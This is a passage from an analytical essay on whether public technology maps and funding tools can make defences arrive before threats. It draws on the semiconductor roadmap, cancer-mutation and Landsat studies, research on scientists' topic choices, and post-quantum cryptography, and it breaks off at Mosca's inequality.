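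Defences against large catastrophes often combine the two problems. In the example, the sampler firm and the reader firm need each other, but someone pays each of them 5 for a working detector. A hospital might pay for a detector that protects its own patients, but it has much less reason to pay for the protection an early warning gives other countries. Suppose buyers would pay each firm only 1.5, even though the detector is worth 40 to the world. Each half costs 2, so neither firm would build even if it were certain that the other would. Persuading the firms to trust each other would help only if someone also raised the payment above 2.

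The more a firm stands to gain from the finished product, the less confident it needs to be in its partner. The confidence it needs is the cost of its half divided by its gain. If its half costs 2, it needs 80 per cent confidence for a gain of 2.5, 40 per cent for a gain of 5 and 20 per cent for a gain of 10. Where ordinary customers already want the finished product, a public map may be enough. For defences without such customers, which probably include most of those against pandemics and other global risks, a map is likely to change much only if someone also provides money or imposes a duty.

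### How a forecast becomes a commitment

A published forecast gives firms information to use in their calculations, but research in the sociology of expectations suggests that it can also come to feel like an obligation. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip studied the rise of membrane technology, which filters liquids and gases. People in this field spent much of their time asking what Shell was planning, what Japan was funding and how far companies in California had got, although engineers are supposed to start from a problem and look for a solution. They were afraid of being left behind in a field that everyone described as promising.

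In this account, somebody makes a broad promise about a technology. Funders, users and regulators become interested and turn the promise into specific requirements, such as a membrane that can do a certain job at a certain price. Researchers accept money to meet those requirements, and other people judge their progress by them. Depending on the results, supporters strengthen, qualify or drop the promise, and the cycle starts again. Meanwhile, each participant's work convinces the others that the field is real. One person in the industry took a university researcher's work on its history as a sign that membranes had to be taken seriously.

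A technology tree could supply both the promise and the requirements, because each node on the path to a defence is already a fairly specific thing to ask for. The best-known similar case is chip makers' use of a shared roadmap, although the fact that they used it doesn't show how much it changed what they did.

There are several points at which the cycle can break down. A promise such as "better biosecurity" is too vague for anyone to turn into a requirement, so nobody can be late in meeting it. Supporters will tolerate some gap between promises and results, but a defence whose first milestone is fifteen years away gives them nothing to judge in the meantime, and the funding may go to a field with news to report. Above all, the membrane firms were afraid of losing a market to competitors. A firm has no such fear about a defence that nobody has offered to buy. (The same fear could also draw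 developers to the dangerous nodes on a map, where there may be plenty of customers.)

Competition, shared visions and recognition that something is important can all motivate developers, but Sandberg concludes from work on green technologies that such enthusiasm "is rarely strong enough on its own".

The cycle can also reinforce a poor forecast. Once people have built careers and laboratories around a forecast, they have reasons to stick to it even if a better route appears. A widely shared forecast based on Clarke's article might have strongly committed developers to crewed relay stations.

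### Attaching money and duties to nodes

Grants, prizes and purchase commitments differ in who bears the risk of failure. A grant pays for work in advance, so it suits a bottleneck that no firm can afford to work on, and the funder bears the loss if the work fails. Sandberg notes that academic research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily", though moving scientists to a new subject has drawbacks. A prize pays only if the work succeeds, so the developer needs other funding until then.

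In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a set quantity of a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a stated standard. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged 1.5 billion dollars this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. The promise has to be binding. Suppose a firm spends 50 million dollars developing a detector, and each one then costs 1,000 dollars to make. If a government is the only buyer, it can then offer 1,100 dollars each, and the firm will do better to accept than to sell nothing. A firm that foresees this won't develop the detector. A map can help show governments which detectors they will need and when, but the firm still needs a contract to protect it if a government changes its mind.

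Early purchases can also make a defence cheaper for later buyers. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. If detectors followed the same curve, a commitment large enough to pay for three doublings would cut the price nearly in half.

If a defence needs several firms, a guarantee may be far cheaper than a subsidy. Suppose a funder promises the sampler firm and the reader firm that if only one of them builds its half, it will pay that firm 2.1. A firm that builds then makes 3 if its partner also builds and 0.1 if its partner doesn't, so each firm does better by building in either case. Both build, and the funder pays nothing. In the case of the four firms, doubt about the others isn't what stops any of them from building, so the funder would have to pay for every component. A funder therefore needs to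 know which kind of problem it faces before choosing between a guarantee and a subsidy.

A funder can also make the first investment itself, as visibly as possible. Morris and Shin suggest this may be why public authorities subsidise football stadiums and conference centres in run-down areas, where each private firm's incentive to invest depends heavily on whether others do.

The choice of node matters as much as the form of payment. In the earlier example, a prize for finishing capability A two years sooner would have been wasted, because the defence could not be built until C was ready. A prize for C would have worked, but only if the arrow from C to the defence was correct. Paying for the finished defence avoids that risk because developers are free to find another route, but they then have to pay for all the earlier steps themselves. The funder must also be able to tell whether it got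 what it paid for. Sandberg's conditions for solving a problem with technology include that people can assess the effects by relatively unambiguous criteria. It is much harder to write a contract for "resilience" than for a virus detector, where the contract can specify how many particles the detector must find in a cubic metre of air and how many false alarms it may give in a month.

Regulation can create demand even when no buyer has budgeted for a technology. If a government announces that every large airport must have a detector from year 10, and a detector takes six years to develop, firms know they have to start by year 4. Firms have to believe the deadline, and a public map showing that the remaining steps fit comfortably into ten years makes it harder for the industry to argue that nobody could comply.

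Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, can also push companies to adopt safety technologies. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugs had no reliable radios for hearing weather forecasts. Few tug owners provided such radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A public map could strengthen similar claims, since a company would struggle to argue that it didn't know about a safeguard marked on a map its own engineers helped draw. That might also make the company's lawyers reluctant to let the engineers take part.

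Liability works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose an activity has a 5 per cent chance of causing damage of 100, and a safeguard that costs 2 would prevent it. A company that expected to pay for all the damage would save 5 on average by spending 2. But a company worth only 20 can't lose more than 20, so its expected loss is 1, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance would restore some of the incentive if insurers covered the full damage and charged less to companies with the safeguard. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the insurers too, a regulator would have to require the safeguard directly.

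## Did the semiconductor industry's roadmap change what was developed and when?

From 1992, American chip makers and their suppliers published a shared roadmap of the technologies they would need and when. Within a few years, new generations of chips were arriving every two years instead of every three. The roadmap probably helped, but competition gave firms a strong reason to speed up anyway, and nobody has separated the two effects. There is more direct evidence that the roadmap changed which component technologies firms worked on.

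### How rival firms drew up one roadmap

In the mid-1980s, Japanese firms overtook American ones in chip sales. After a Pentagon advisory board warned in 1987 that this threatened national security, the US government agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers with a budget of $200 million a year. *International Technology Roadmaps*, by SEMATECH insiders Spencer and Seidel, traces the roadmap to planning workshops that the consortium's future members began holding in 1987. In 1991, a government committee brought together nearly 100 experts to ask whether American firms could develop the chips expected in the early 2000s about one generation sooner. The industry generally thought they could, but some people doubted that it would pay.

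The industry's trade body then took over the work. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, chaired the committee, and in November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days. They began with a table of targets for each generation of chips until 2007, including the size of the smallest features, the memory capacity and the cost of processing the silicon. Eleven working groups, on subjects such as packaging and lithography (printing circuit patterns on silicon with light), then worked out what their fields would have to deliver. They also divided up the production cost, allotting 35 per cent to lithography. Almost 300 people met to update the roadmap in 1994.

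A new generation of chips needs all of its components, so a single late one can hold up the rest. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) reports that the planners therefore looked for likely "showstoppers" and stepped up research on them. Later editions of the roadmap used colours to show how close the industry was to each target. According to Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, white meant manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody had one yet. Engineers called the red part of a table the "redbrick wall".

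Irei notes that the roadmap came with no research budget and that no person or organisation had the job of meeting its targets. It cost about $1 million a year to produce, and the industry gave it away worldwide.

### From three years to two

Chip makers had a shared forecast long before they had a roadmap. In 1965, Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In practice, memory chip capacity quadrupled about every three years. No law of physics required any of these rates. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, suggests that until the 1980s the forecast came true partly because people believed it. Each firm planned around the schedule because it expected its rivals to keep to it.

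In 1992, SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval between generations of chip technology from three years to two. Engineers name each generation after the size of its smallest features, in nanometres (nm). The table compares the dates in the 1994 roadmap with the actual dates.

| Generation | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Actual arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 |
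| 130 nm | 2004 | 2001 |

By 2001, the industry was three years ahead of its 1994 plan. In a 2003 talk, Moore said it was amazing to see such a curve accelerate when he would have expected it to level off.

The dates are weak evidence for the roadmap's influence, though. The 1994 edition still had three-year intervals, so its dates can't have caused the 250 nm generation to arrive early. The industry adopted the two-year interval in the 1997 roadmap, after firms had achieved it once. In the 1999 edition, the planners called for a return to a longer interval, and firms ignored them. If the roadmap sped up the industry, it probably did so much less by setting dates than by showing suppliers what chip makers would need.

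This is also a problem for the popular view that Moore's law is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick (2006) observes that the law's record does not seem to justify the praise it receives. If a three-year forecast had been purely self-fulfilling, the interval would have stayed at three years.

### How much faster did prices fall?

Flamm measured progress by quality-adjusted prices, which track what buyers pay for the same performance. Microprocessor prices fell by 40 per cent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. For memory chips, the annual rate of decline rose from 8 to 48 per cent.

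The change in memory prices looks less remarkable over a longer period. In his earlier paper, Flamm found that prices for the main type of memory chip fell by about 40 per cent a year from 1975 to 1985, before there was any roadmap. The slow decline in the early 1990s came at the end of an unusual decade of trade disputes, followed by a surge in demand for personal computers. Something besides the roadmap was evidently affecting the whole industry, because price trends also improved for simple components that don't depend on the newest manufacturing methods. Power transistor prices went from falling by 1 per cent a year to falling by 10 per cent, and diode prices went from rising by 4 per cent a year to falling by 9 per cent.

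Flamm also calculated how much of the faster decline could have come from the shorter interval. In his model, each generation of chips has four times as many components as the last. Because the components are smaller and engineers design them more cleverly, the chip itself is only about 1.4 times as large. If a given area of silicon always costs the same to process, the cost per component falls to 1.4/4, or 0.35, of its previous level with each generation. With *n* years between generations, the cost therefore falls each year by

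1 − 0.35^(1/*n*)

That is a fall of 30 per cent a year for a three-year interval and 41 per cent for a two-year one. On the measure Flamm was using at the time, memory chip and microprocessor prices both fell by more than 60 per cent a year in the late 1990s. The shorter interval explains about 11 percentage points of that, and Flamm attributed much of the rest to temporary causes such as swings in demand and shorter product lives. Only some unknown part of the 11 points is due to the roadmap, because they measure the whole effect of moving faster.

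### Competition as the rival explanation

Flamm also names competition as a cause of the acceleration. By the 1990s, Korean firms had become major producers and Taiwanese firms were growing quickly. A chip maker that waited three years between generations risked losing customers to one that waited two. Firms repeatedly called for a slower pace so they could recover their investments, but none could safely slow down unless it knew its rivals would too.

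Competition explains why firms wanted to go faster, but not fully how they managed it. Many separate suppliers had to improve their machines and materials in time for each generation, and public knowledge can help with that kind of coordination problem. Flamm thinks it may be impossible to tell how much of the faster pace came from the coordination itself and how much came from chip makers announcing specific targets, which convinced suppliers that the pace was about to increase. He had helped shape US policy towards SEMATECH as a government official, so he isn't a hostile critic.

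Irei, who studied the roadmap's published editions, likewise concluded that cause and effect "remains difficult to demonstrate". There is also no obvious comparison group, since Flamm knew of no other global high-technology industry whose main producers all planned together in such detail.

### What Intel did with it

*The coordination of investment in systems of complementary assets* (Miller and O'Leary, 2002) examines investment at Intel from 1996 to 2000, using confidential documents and interviews with 33 of the company's executives and managers. Managers who wanted money for a project had to show both that it would make a profit and that it fitted a technology roadmap. Intel based its own internal roadmaps partly on the industry's.

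Miller and O'Leary estimated what it would have cost Intel if its 250 nm manufacturing process had arrived three months later than the Pentium II processor designed for it. Intel would have had to make the chip with the older process, which yielded 58 good chips per wafer instead of 120. Each chip would have cost $94 instead of $70. Over the 20 million chips sold in a quarter, the extra cost would have been $480 million, or nearly 6 per cent of Intel's operating income for 1998.

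Intel also influenced what went into the industry's roadmap. In 1994, its executives calculated that two-year intervals would probably be more profitable for the company than three-year ones. They then negotiated with other chip makers and suppliers, and the 1997 roadmap included the two-year intervals. Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Moore and his associates established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of the whole industry. Intel depended on other companies for materials and equipment, so it needed them to keep up. In Lécuyer's account, managing the roadmaps skilfully helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

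On this evidence, the roadmap was partly a way for a very large customer to tell its suppliers what it planned to buy. Most defences against global risks probably have no such customer.

### Which components came first

The clearest effects are on particular components. One of the early workshops concluded that chips with more than two layers of wiring would need a way to flatten the insulation between the layers. Spencer and Seidel say this led SEMATECH to concentrate on a polishing technique, which Moore credits IBM with inventing. According to Moore, chips could not have gone beyond two or three layers of metal without it, and by 2003 they had seven. The planners of the 1992 roadmap also found that investment was unbalanced between manufacturing and other fields such as design, testing and packaging. SEMATECH's board responded in 1993 by starting work on those fields. Both examples come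 from insiders, but each describes a specific finding and the decision that followed it.

Companies also spent their own money on problems likely to halt progress. In 1995, Intel, Texas Instruments and Motorola bought a joint stake in Silicon Valley Group, a fairly small lithography supplier, to make sure enough of its machines would be available. Two years later, Intel, Motorola and AMD formed a consortium that invested $250 million in research on extreme ultraviolet lithography, one of several candidate methods for making features of 100 nm and below.

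The planners were less good at predicting which route would work. Chip makers didn't use extreme ultraviolet light in mass production until about 2019, long after they had passed 100 nm, because engineers kept finding ways to print finer lines with the older kind of light. In 2003, Moore described printing 50 nm lines with 193 nm light, which he would once have thought impossible. Participants in the lithography workshop of the late 1980s had made a similar mistake. They listed X-rays as an option for the 350 nm generation but overlooked extending an existing light source, an option the industry did not choose until 1994. When a map has several routes to the same capability, experts may be too quick to give up on the one already in use.

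Speeding up some components can also mean that others are not ready in time. The 1994 roadmap scheduled larger silicon wafers, 300 mm across, to arrive with the 180 nm generation. That generation came two years early, before the equipment for the larger wafers was ready. In October 1997, Intel postponed the wafers to the following generation, and one of its managers told Miller and O'Leary, "We have outrun the availability of equipment." Intel also put off the launch of a large new processor, code-named Merced, partly because the wafer delay raised its expected cost and partly because of problems with its design.

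Irei's best example of early warning concerns the cells that store data in memory chips. In 2001, the planners saw that existing methods would not produce the cells they wanted for 2013, so they marked that year's entry red. Researchers started looking for alternatives, had a solution by 2007, and overcame the problem by 2013, which Irei considers barely in time. The 2001 target for 2013 was a cell of 0.0041 square micrometres. Over the next decade, later editions moved that target as high as 0.0061 and as low as 0.0031. The 2013 edition put it at 0.0047, which is close to the original for a forecast made twelve years ahead. It is hard to know when the research would have begun without a roadmap, since memory makers had strong reasons to look for the same limits themselves.

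### Safety was a side issue

These components were all parts of a product that the industry already wanted to sell. The case shows that firms can reorder work on complementary parts when they share a goal, and they could just as easily use the same method to speed up a dangerous technology. It doesn't directly test whether a map can shorten an exposure window, because none of the components was a defence that had to arrive before a threat.

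Safety had a small place in the roadmap. A 1992 working group covered environment, safety and health, and by 1994 it had concluded that engineers would need to address these requirements while developing each new process. The group considered how to make chips safely, not what people might do with them. The arrangement may still be worth copying, because it makes protection one of the requirements for a new generation of technology instead of a separate project that can fall behind. But neither Flamm nor Irei measured whether the group caused any protective technology to be developed sooner.

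### Why it was possible to agree

The chip industry had several advantages that a safety map may lack. The most obvious is that firms had a financial incentive to use the roadmap without being given a grant, since a firm could lose $480 million through three months of bad timing.

The industry also had few enough firms for them to negotiate with one another. Miller and O'Leary report that SEMATECH's 13 members made over 80 per cent of American chips, so suppliers could learn the plans of most of their American customers from the roadmap. Chip technology was also unusually predictable. Irei explains that engineers could calculate requirements 15 years ahead because they had a simple formula for how a chip's properties change as its parts shrink; nobody has a comparable formula for pandemic defences.

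Companies also needed legal protection to agree on a roadmap, because competitors who jointly decide when to introduce new technology may be breaking antitrust law. A 1984 US law gave registered research consortia partial immunity. The planners also kept business plans out of the roadmap, and the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) states that it is for technology assessment only, without regard to commercial considerations. Flamm nevertheless warned that governments might have to reconsider the line between cooperation and collusion, since firms that can agree to speed up the introduction of technology can also agree to delay it. Developers who wanted to delay a dangerous technology together would face the same legal question.

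### The end of the roadmap

American firms didn't lead in every technology that a new generation of chips needed, and in 1998 their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join the roadmap. The national roadmap became international and was fully revised every two years. The association announced the final edition in July 2016 in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation*. The official reason was that research needs were changing and the industry wanted new ways to meet them, but Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy* reported that the association had told participants there would be no more funding.

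By then, the conditions that had made the roadmap useful were changing. Irei notes that a new chip factory cost about $14 billion in 2015 and that advanced manufacturing had become concentrated in a few large companies. Those companies may have had less need for a public document to tell suppliers what they wanted. Shrinking components was also getting harder. The redbrick wall for memory cells was 12 years away in 2001 but only four years away in the 2017 edition of the successor roadmap.

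That successor is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which IEEE, a professional body for engineers, began sponsoring in May 2016. Paolo Gargini, who had long led the old roadmap, took charge of it. It covers much more than manufacturing, including data centres, communications and quantum computing. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists editions up to a 2025 update.

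## Do public maps redirect research in other fields?

Nobody could compare the chip industry with a similar industry that had no roadmap. Researchers who study maps of genes and of the Earth's surface can make a better comparison, because the mapmakers reached some areas years before others. In both fields, companies shifted their work towards what the maps revealed. Other research suggests that a safety map may achieve less, because scientists are expensive to redirect and news of one decent option can stop people from looking for a better one.

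### Cancer genes and drug trials

Between 2004 and 2016, laboratories published 168 large studies that catalogued the mutations in different kinds of tumour. *Charted Territory* (Kao, 2023) used these studies to test whether drug companies respond to public maps. One of the studies, published in 2011, linked ovarian cancer to mutations in the BRCA genes. Some companies were already testing drugs called PARP inhibitors against breast cancers with BRCA mutations, so the 2011 study gave them a new use for a drug they already owned. In 2014, regulators approved the first of these drugs, olaparib, for ovarian cancer.

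Kao compared genes within the same cancer, because comparing mapped cancers with unmapped ones would be misleading. The mapmakers tended to start with cancers with plentiful tumour samples, which are often common cancers that attract more trials anyway. The data cover 30,223 gene-cancer pairs and show whether anyone started a phase II trial (the first major test of whether a drug works) for each pair in each year. In 89 per cent of the mapping studies, researchers had read every gene, so they hadn't picked genes that already looked promising.

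Before a mutation became public, companies started a phase II trial in about 1.4 per cent of pairs each year. Publication raised that by 0.94 percentage points, or 66 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 22 to 109 per cent. An earlier abstract by Kao put the increase at 50 per cent. Before publication, trials followed similar trends in pairs that later had a mutation reported and in pairs that didn't, which makes it less likely that companies were already moving towards these genes. Trials run by governments, universities and hospitals rose by 27 per cent, but that could easily be due to chance.

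Companies responded most to the strongest information. News of a "driver" mutation, one that probably makes the cancer grow, raised the chance of a company trial by 154 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for a "passenger" mutation, which is probably harmless.

Kao also asked which companies responded most. The answer depends on whether one counts extra trials or percentage growth.

| Type of company trial | Yearly chance before publication | Increase in percentage points | Increase in per cent |
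|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs already approved or tested | 1.0% | 0.63 | 64 |
| New drugs | 0.5% | 0.33 | 64 |
| Companies with little genetic data of their own | 1.2% | 0.63 | 51 |
| Companies with a lot of genetic data | 0.3% | 0.25 | 89 |

Kao concludes that the maps favoured companies with existing drugs and companies that had lacked genetic data. Both groups accounted for most of the extra trials, but they had also run most of the trials before the maps. Trials of old and new drugs grew by the same proportion, and companies that already had plenty of genetic data increased their trials by a larger proportion than those that had lacked it.

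### Satellite images and gold

From 1972, NASA's Landsat satellites photographed the Earth's land surface, and a government data centre sold the images to anyone for roughly $10 to $50 each. NASA had designed the programme for agriculture, but geologists found that the images also showed large faults in the Earth's crust, where gold is often found.

Some regions waited years for a usable image because the satellites' tape recorders failed or clouds hid the ground. In *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, Nagaraj (2015) used these accidental delays to estimate the images' value to gold companies. The study divides the land surface into 9,493 blocks, each about 185 kilometres across, and covers 740 significant discoveries from 1950 to 1990. It compares changes in discoveries between blocks that received images early and those that received them late or never.

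In an average year, explorers reported a discovery in 0.19 per cent of blocks. Having images raised a block's chance by 0.15 to 0.16 percentage points, nearly doubling it. If the same increase applied to every block, there would be about 15 more discoveries a year worldwide. The increase took about seven years to appear, whereas company trials in the cancer study responded within about two, partly because starting a trial takes less time than finding a deposit.

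Nagaraj also used a region's usual cloudiness to predict when a block would get a clear image. By that method, a reported discovery was about 6.5 times as likely in a mapped block, which seems far too large. Nagaraj says the method may not be valid here, so the evidence for the doubling comes mainly from the first comparison.

The published version, *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022), reports that new entrants' share of discoveries rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. The entrants were small companies that relied on investors' money and owned no mines. Established companies still made about three-quarters of the extra discoveries, but the small companies' discoveries grew much more in proportion. Kao emphasised absolute increases and Nagaraj proportional ones, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to about whether public maps help established companies or new entrants.

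The images had about three times as much effect in places where mining companies liked the property rights and regulations. In the least attractive places, they didn't help small companies at all. (The measure of local conditions comes from a 2014 survey of mining executives, so it may not describe the 1970s very well.)

### More research, or the same research moved?

Both studies measure the difference between places with encouraging information and places without it, and that difference can grow even if the total number of discoveries doesn't. Suppose explorers would have found ten deposits in region A and ten in region B. After seeing images of A, they move some teams there from B and find 13 deposits in A and seven in B. A now has nearly twice as many discoveries as B, but the total is still 20.

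Kao acknowledges that the cancer data don't show whether the extra trials replaced trials on genes without known mutations. Nagaraj suspects that small companies moved from regions with poor institutions to mapped regions with better ones.

A safety map could succeed by redirecting researchers, even if total research doesn't increase. If people leave work on a threat to build the defence against it, the defence could be developed first. The result would be poor if they left work on another, equally urgent defence, so anyone evaluating a safety map would need to find out where the new people had worked before.

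### When information narrows the search

A map can also make research worse if it shows only one of the options. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, named this problem after the old joke about someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. In their version, the searchers act sensibly and the information is accurate.

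Suppose five laboratories choose among five approaches to a disease, in two rounds of work. With numbers from the paper's model, each approach has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6, and a 70 per cent chance of being worth nothing, so an untested approach is worth 3.6 on average. Everyone sees all the results after the first round, and several laboratories can use the same approach without reducing its value.

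Without a map, the laboratories test all five approaches in the first round and switch to the best one in the second. Their chance of finding an approach worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and each laboratory can expect a total of about 14.6 over the two rounds.

Now somebody publishes a map that correctly shows that one approach is worth 6. A laboratory that uses this approach in both rounds gets 12. If it tests an unknown approach first, it can expect 3.6 in the first round and 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8 in the second, for a total of 11.4. So it takes the known approach, and so do the other four. Each ends up with 12 instead of 14.6, and they have no chance of finding the approach worth 15.

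If only one laboratory tested an unknown approach, it would lose 0.6, but its results would be worth an average of 1.8 to each of the other four. It ignores this benefit because the others receive it. If four laboratories tested unknown approaches and the fifth used the known one, the five would average about 15.4, more than they would without a map. A funder could bring this about by paying 1.5 to each laboratory that tests an unknown approach, which would cost 6 and raise the group's total from 60 to about 77. In this example, the map does harm only because nobody funds the tests it discourages.

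Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a similar game in which 180 people, in groups of five, searched five mountains for hidden gems. Showing them a medium-value gem at the start reduced the group's earnings by about 5 per cent and its chance of finding the best gem by 56 per cent, compared with showing them nothing. Showing them a low-value gem made no clear difference. The effect of the medium-value gem weakened when a gem lost its value if more than three players chose it, and disappeared when only one player could profit from each gem.

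They then looked for the same pattern in research on genes that cause disease. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder. Scientists concentrated on APOA1 and did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and identified the gene responsible by 1991, although the two diseases had similar numbers of publications.

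Among thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The abstract reports a difference of 16 percentage points and the introduction a delay of 2.8 years, but the main regression gives 11 points and 1.7 years. Breakthroughs may be missing for some diseases because there is no better gene to find, but the delay also appeared among diseases that eventually had a breakthrough. Scientists tend to study genes shared with mice first because mouse experiments are cheaper, and a check using this tendency found an effect in the same direction. One weakness is that the database's score for a gene rises with the number of sources that support it, so it partly measures how much attention the gene has received.

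As a remedy, Hoelzemann and colleagues propose "floodlights", maps that cover the whole search space. The cancer maps came close, since most covered every gene. But complete coverage isn't always enough. More than two decades after scientists mapped all the human genes, approved drugs target fewer than 10 per cent of them.

A technology tree could easily concentrate research on the routes it shows. Maps drawn from papers and patents show routes that somebody has already tried, and a funder who sees one plausible route to a defence may stop looking for others. The danger is probably greatest for defences that anyone may use freely, since a laboratory then loses little by pursuing the same route as everyone else. Mapmakers could reduce this danger by including untested routes, labelled as such, and asking funders to pay for a few.

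### What it costs to redirect a scientist

The cancer and gold maps came without funding, but the companies that used them expected to sell something. University scientists depend on grants, and Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, has estimated how much grant money it takes to change what they study. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier work, looked at who applied, and inferred how much money would compensate them for moving further from that work.

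According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, scientists would expect about $4 million to change the content of their research by 30 per cent, much more than any of the NIH's usual grants. Changes of that size are common in the data. An earlier abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price of even a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the existing funding.

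Similarity to a scientist's past work influences their choice of topic far more than money does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a topic has about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applies as being at the 80th percentile. A map published without money will therefore mostly attract scientists who were already close to the work. That could still be useful. Mapmakers who have found the step delaying a defence could contact the laboratories whose work is closest to it, which would be the cheapest to recruit.

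If no laboratory does closely related research, redirecting research quickly becomes expensive. Myers's figure implies a cost of about $20 million for a defence that needs five laboratories to change direction by 30 per cent. The funding may also have to continue for a long time. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals who won or lost because of the NIH's budget limits. The winners published more, and on the intended topic, but both effects faded after four to five years, so a defence that needs fifteen years of work could lose its researchers twice before it was finished.

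Redirecting scientists costs extra, but *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) finds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the expense. The estimates come from biomedical researchers with long, specialised training, and people in a field such as software may find it easier to switch.

Drug companies could respond so quickly to the cancer maps partly because testing an existing drug against another cancer is a fairly small change of direction, and they can often skip the early safety trials. Similarly, the defences that a public map can speed up most easily may be new uses of things that already exist.

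### Do organisations gain from helping to draw a roadmap?

People who help to make a map may respond to it more than people who only read it. The Vanderbilt University study *Organizational impacts of participation in industry-level collective action (technology roadmaps)* provides evidence on this, using survey answers from 128 participants in roadmaps for six industries, including concrete, magnesium and electronics. The survey covered effects such as changes in planning, the pace of innovation and new partnerships.

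An organisation reported a larger effect if it had been keen to take part, if its executives supported the work, and if its representative had more research and development experience. For the participants as a group, the effect was larger where the roadmap was clear and thorough and where the industry changed quickly.

These are correlations among people who chose to take part. A company whose executives support a roadmap may already have been planning the same investments, and the study has no comparison group of similar companies that stayed out. The study is therefore more useful for deciding whom to invite than for judging whether a roadmap works. A safety group choosing between a public relations officer and an experienced engineer with an interested boss should invite the engineer.

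### From genes and gold to future technologies

The cancer maps and the satellite images contained new facts. Researchers had to sequence hundreds of tumours for a typical cancer map, and Kao estimates that all 168 studies cost about $2.2 billion. Kao also roughly estimates that they led to about four extra drug approvals, worth $2.7 billion to $4.1 billion. A technology tree is much cheaper because it mostly arranges what specialists already know. Jansen's graph of research prerequisites cost about $80,000 to compute. Specialists may therefore learn little from a tree about their own field, and its largest effect could be on funders and on companies from neighbouring fields.

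A technology tree also provides weaker evidence than a map of cancer mutations. A company can check whether a tumour has a mutation, but an arrow between two technologies that nobody has built is a judgement. Since drug companies responded four times as strongly to driver mutations as to passenger mutations, developers may respond only weakly to uncertain arrows.

Neither map was meant to make a defence arrive sooner, and neither study measured whether its map changed which technology arrived first. Measuring that would require a designed comparison, such as releasing safety maps for some threats earlier than for others. More research activity also doesn't always make a technology arrive sooner. Kao cites an estimate that the median phase III cancer trial, the large final test before approval, takes 5.7 years. If a map leads ten companies instead of six to start phase II trials, one of the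 drugs is more likely to work, but the phase III trial still takes as long.

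## Has foresight of a threat brought its defence first?

In three well-known cases, people foresaw a harm and tried to change which technology came first. Cryptographers had new codes ready before anyone could build a quantum computer able to break the old ones, but organisations are replacing the old codes so slowly that some secrets may still be exposed. Biologists gave up work towards a dangerous kind of bacterium before anyone could make it, which may delay the threat but doesn't provide a defence. Clean energy became cheap only after fossil fuels had been warming the planet for more than a century.

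### Codes to resist a machine that doesn't exist yet

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and it lets a software company sign its updates so that nobody can forge them. The most common methods rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large number, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a related problem. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Such a machine still doesn't exist. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) puts current devices at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and the attacks are expected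 to need far more.

Shor's result was an unusually precise warning, because it showed which capability would break which codes and why. The dependencies also favoured the defence, since a code that resists quantum computers can be designed without one and run on ordinary computers. The code must rest on a mathematical problem that no known quantum method solves quickly. Robert McEliece had published one such code in 1978, sixteen years before Shor's algorithm.

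For two decades, the response came mostly from university researchers. In 2016 NIST, the US standards agency, invited cryptographers to submit candidates for a new standard. It received 82, and specialists spent the next several years publicly trying to break them. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, one of the later candidates, in about an hour on a single computer.

NIST published its first three post-quantum cryptography standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's result. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, a signature method called SLH-DSA, doesn't depend on lattices, and neither does HQC, a second method for agreeing on keys that NIST chose in 2025.

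### Why inventing the defence first wasn't enough

A published standard protects nobody until computers use it, and an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once the machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca combined these two facts in a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the old codes, and *z* the years until somebody has a quantum computer that can break them. Some data will be exposed if

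*x* + *y* > *z*

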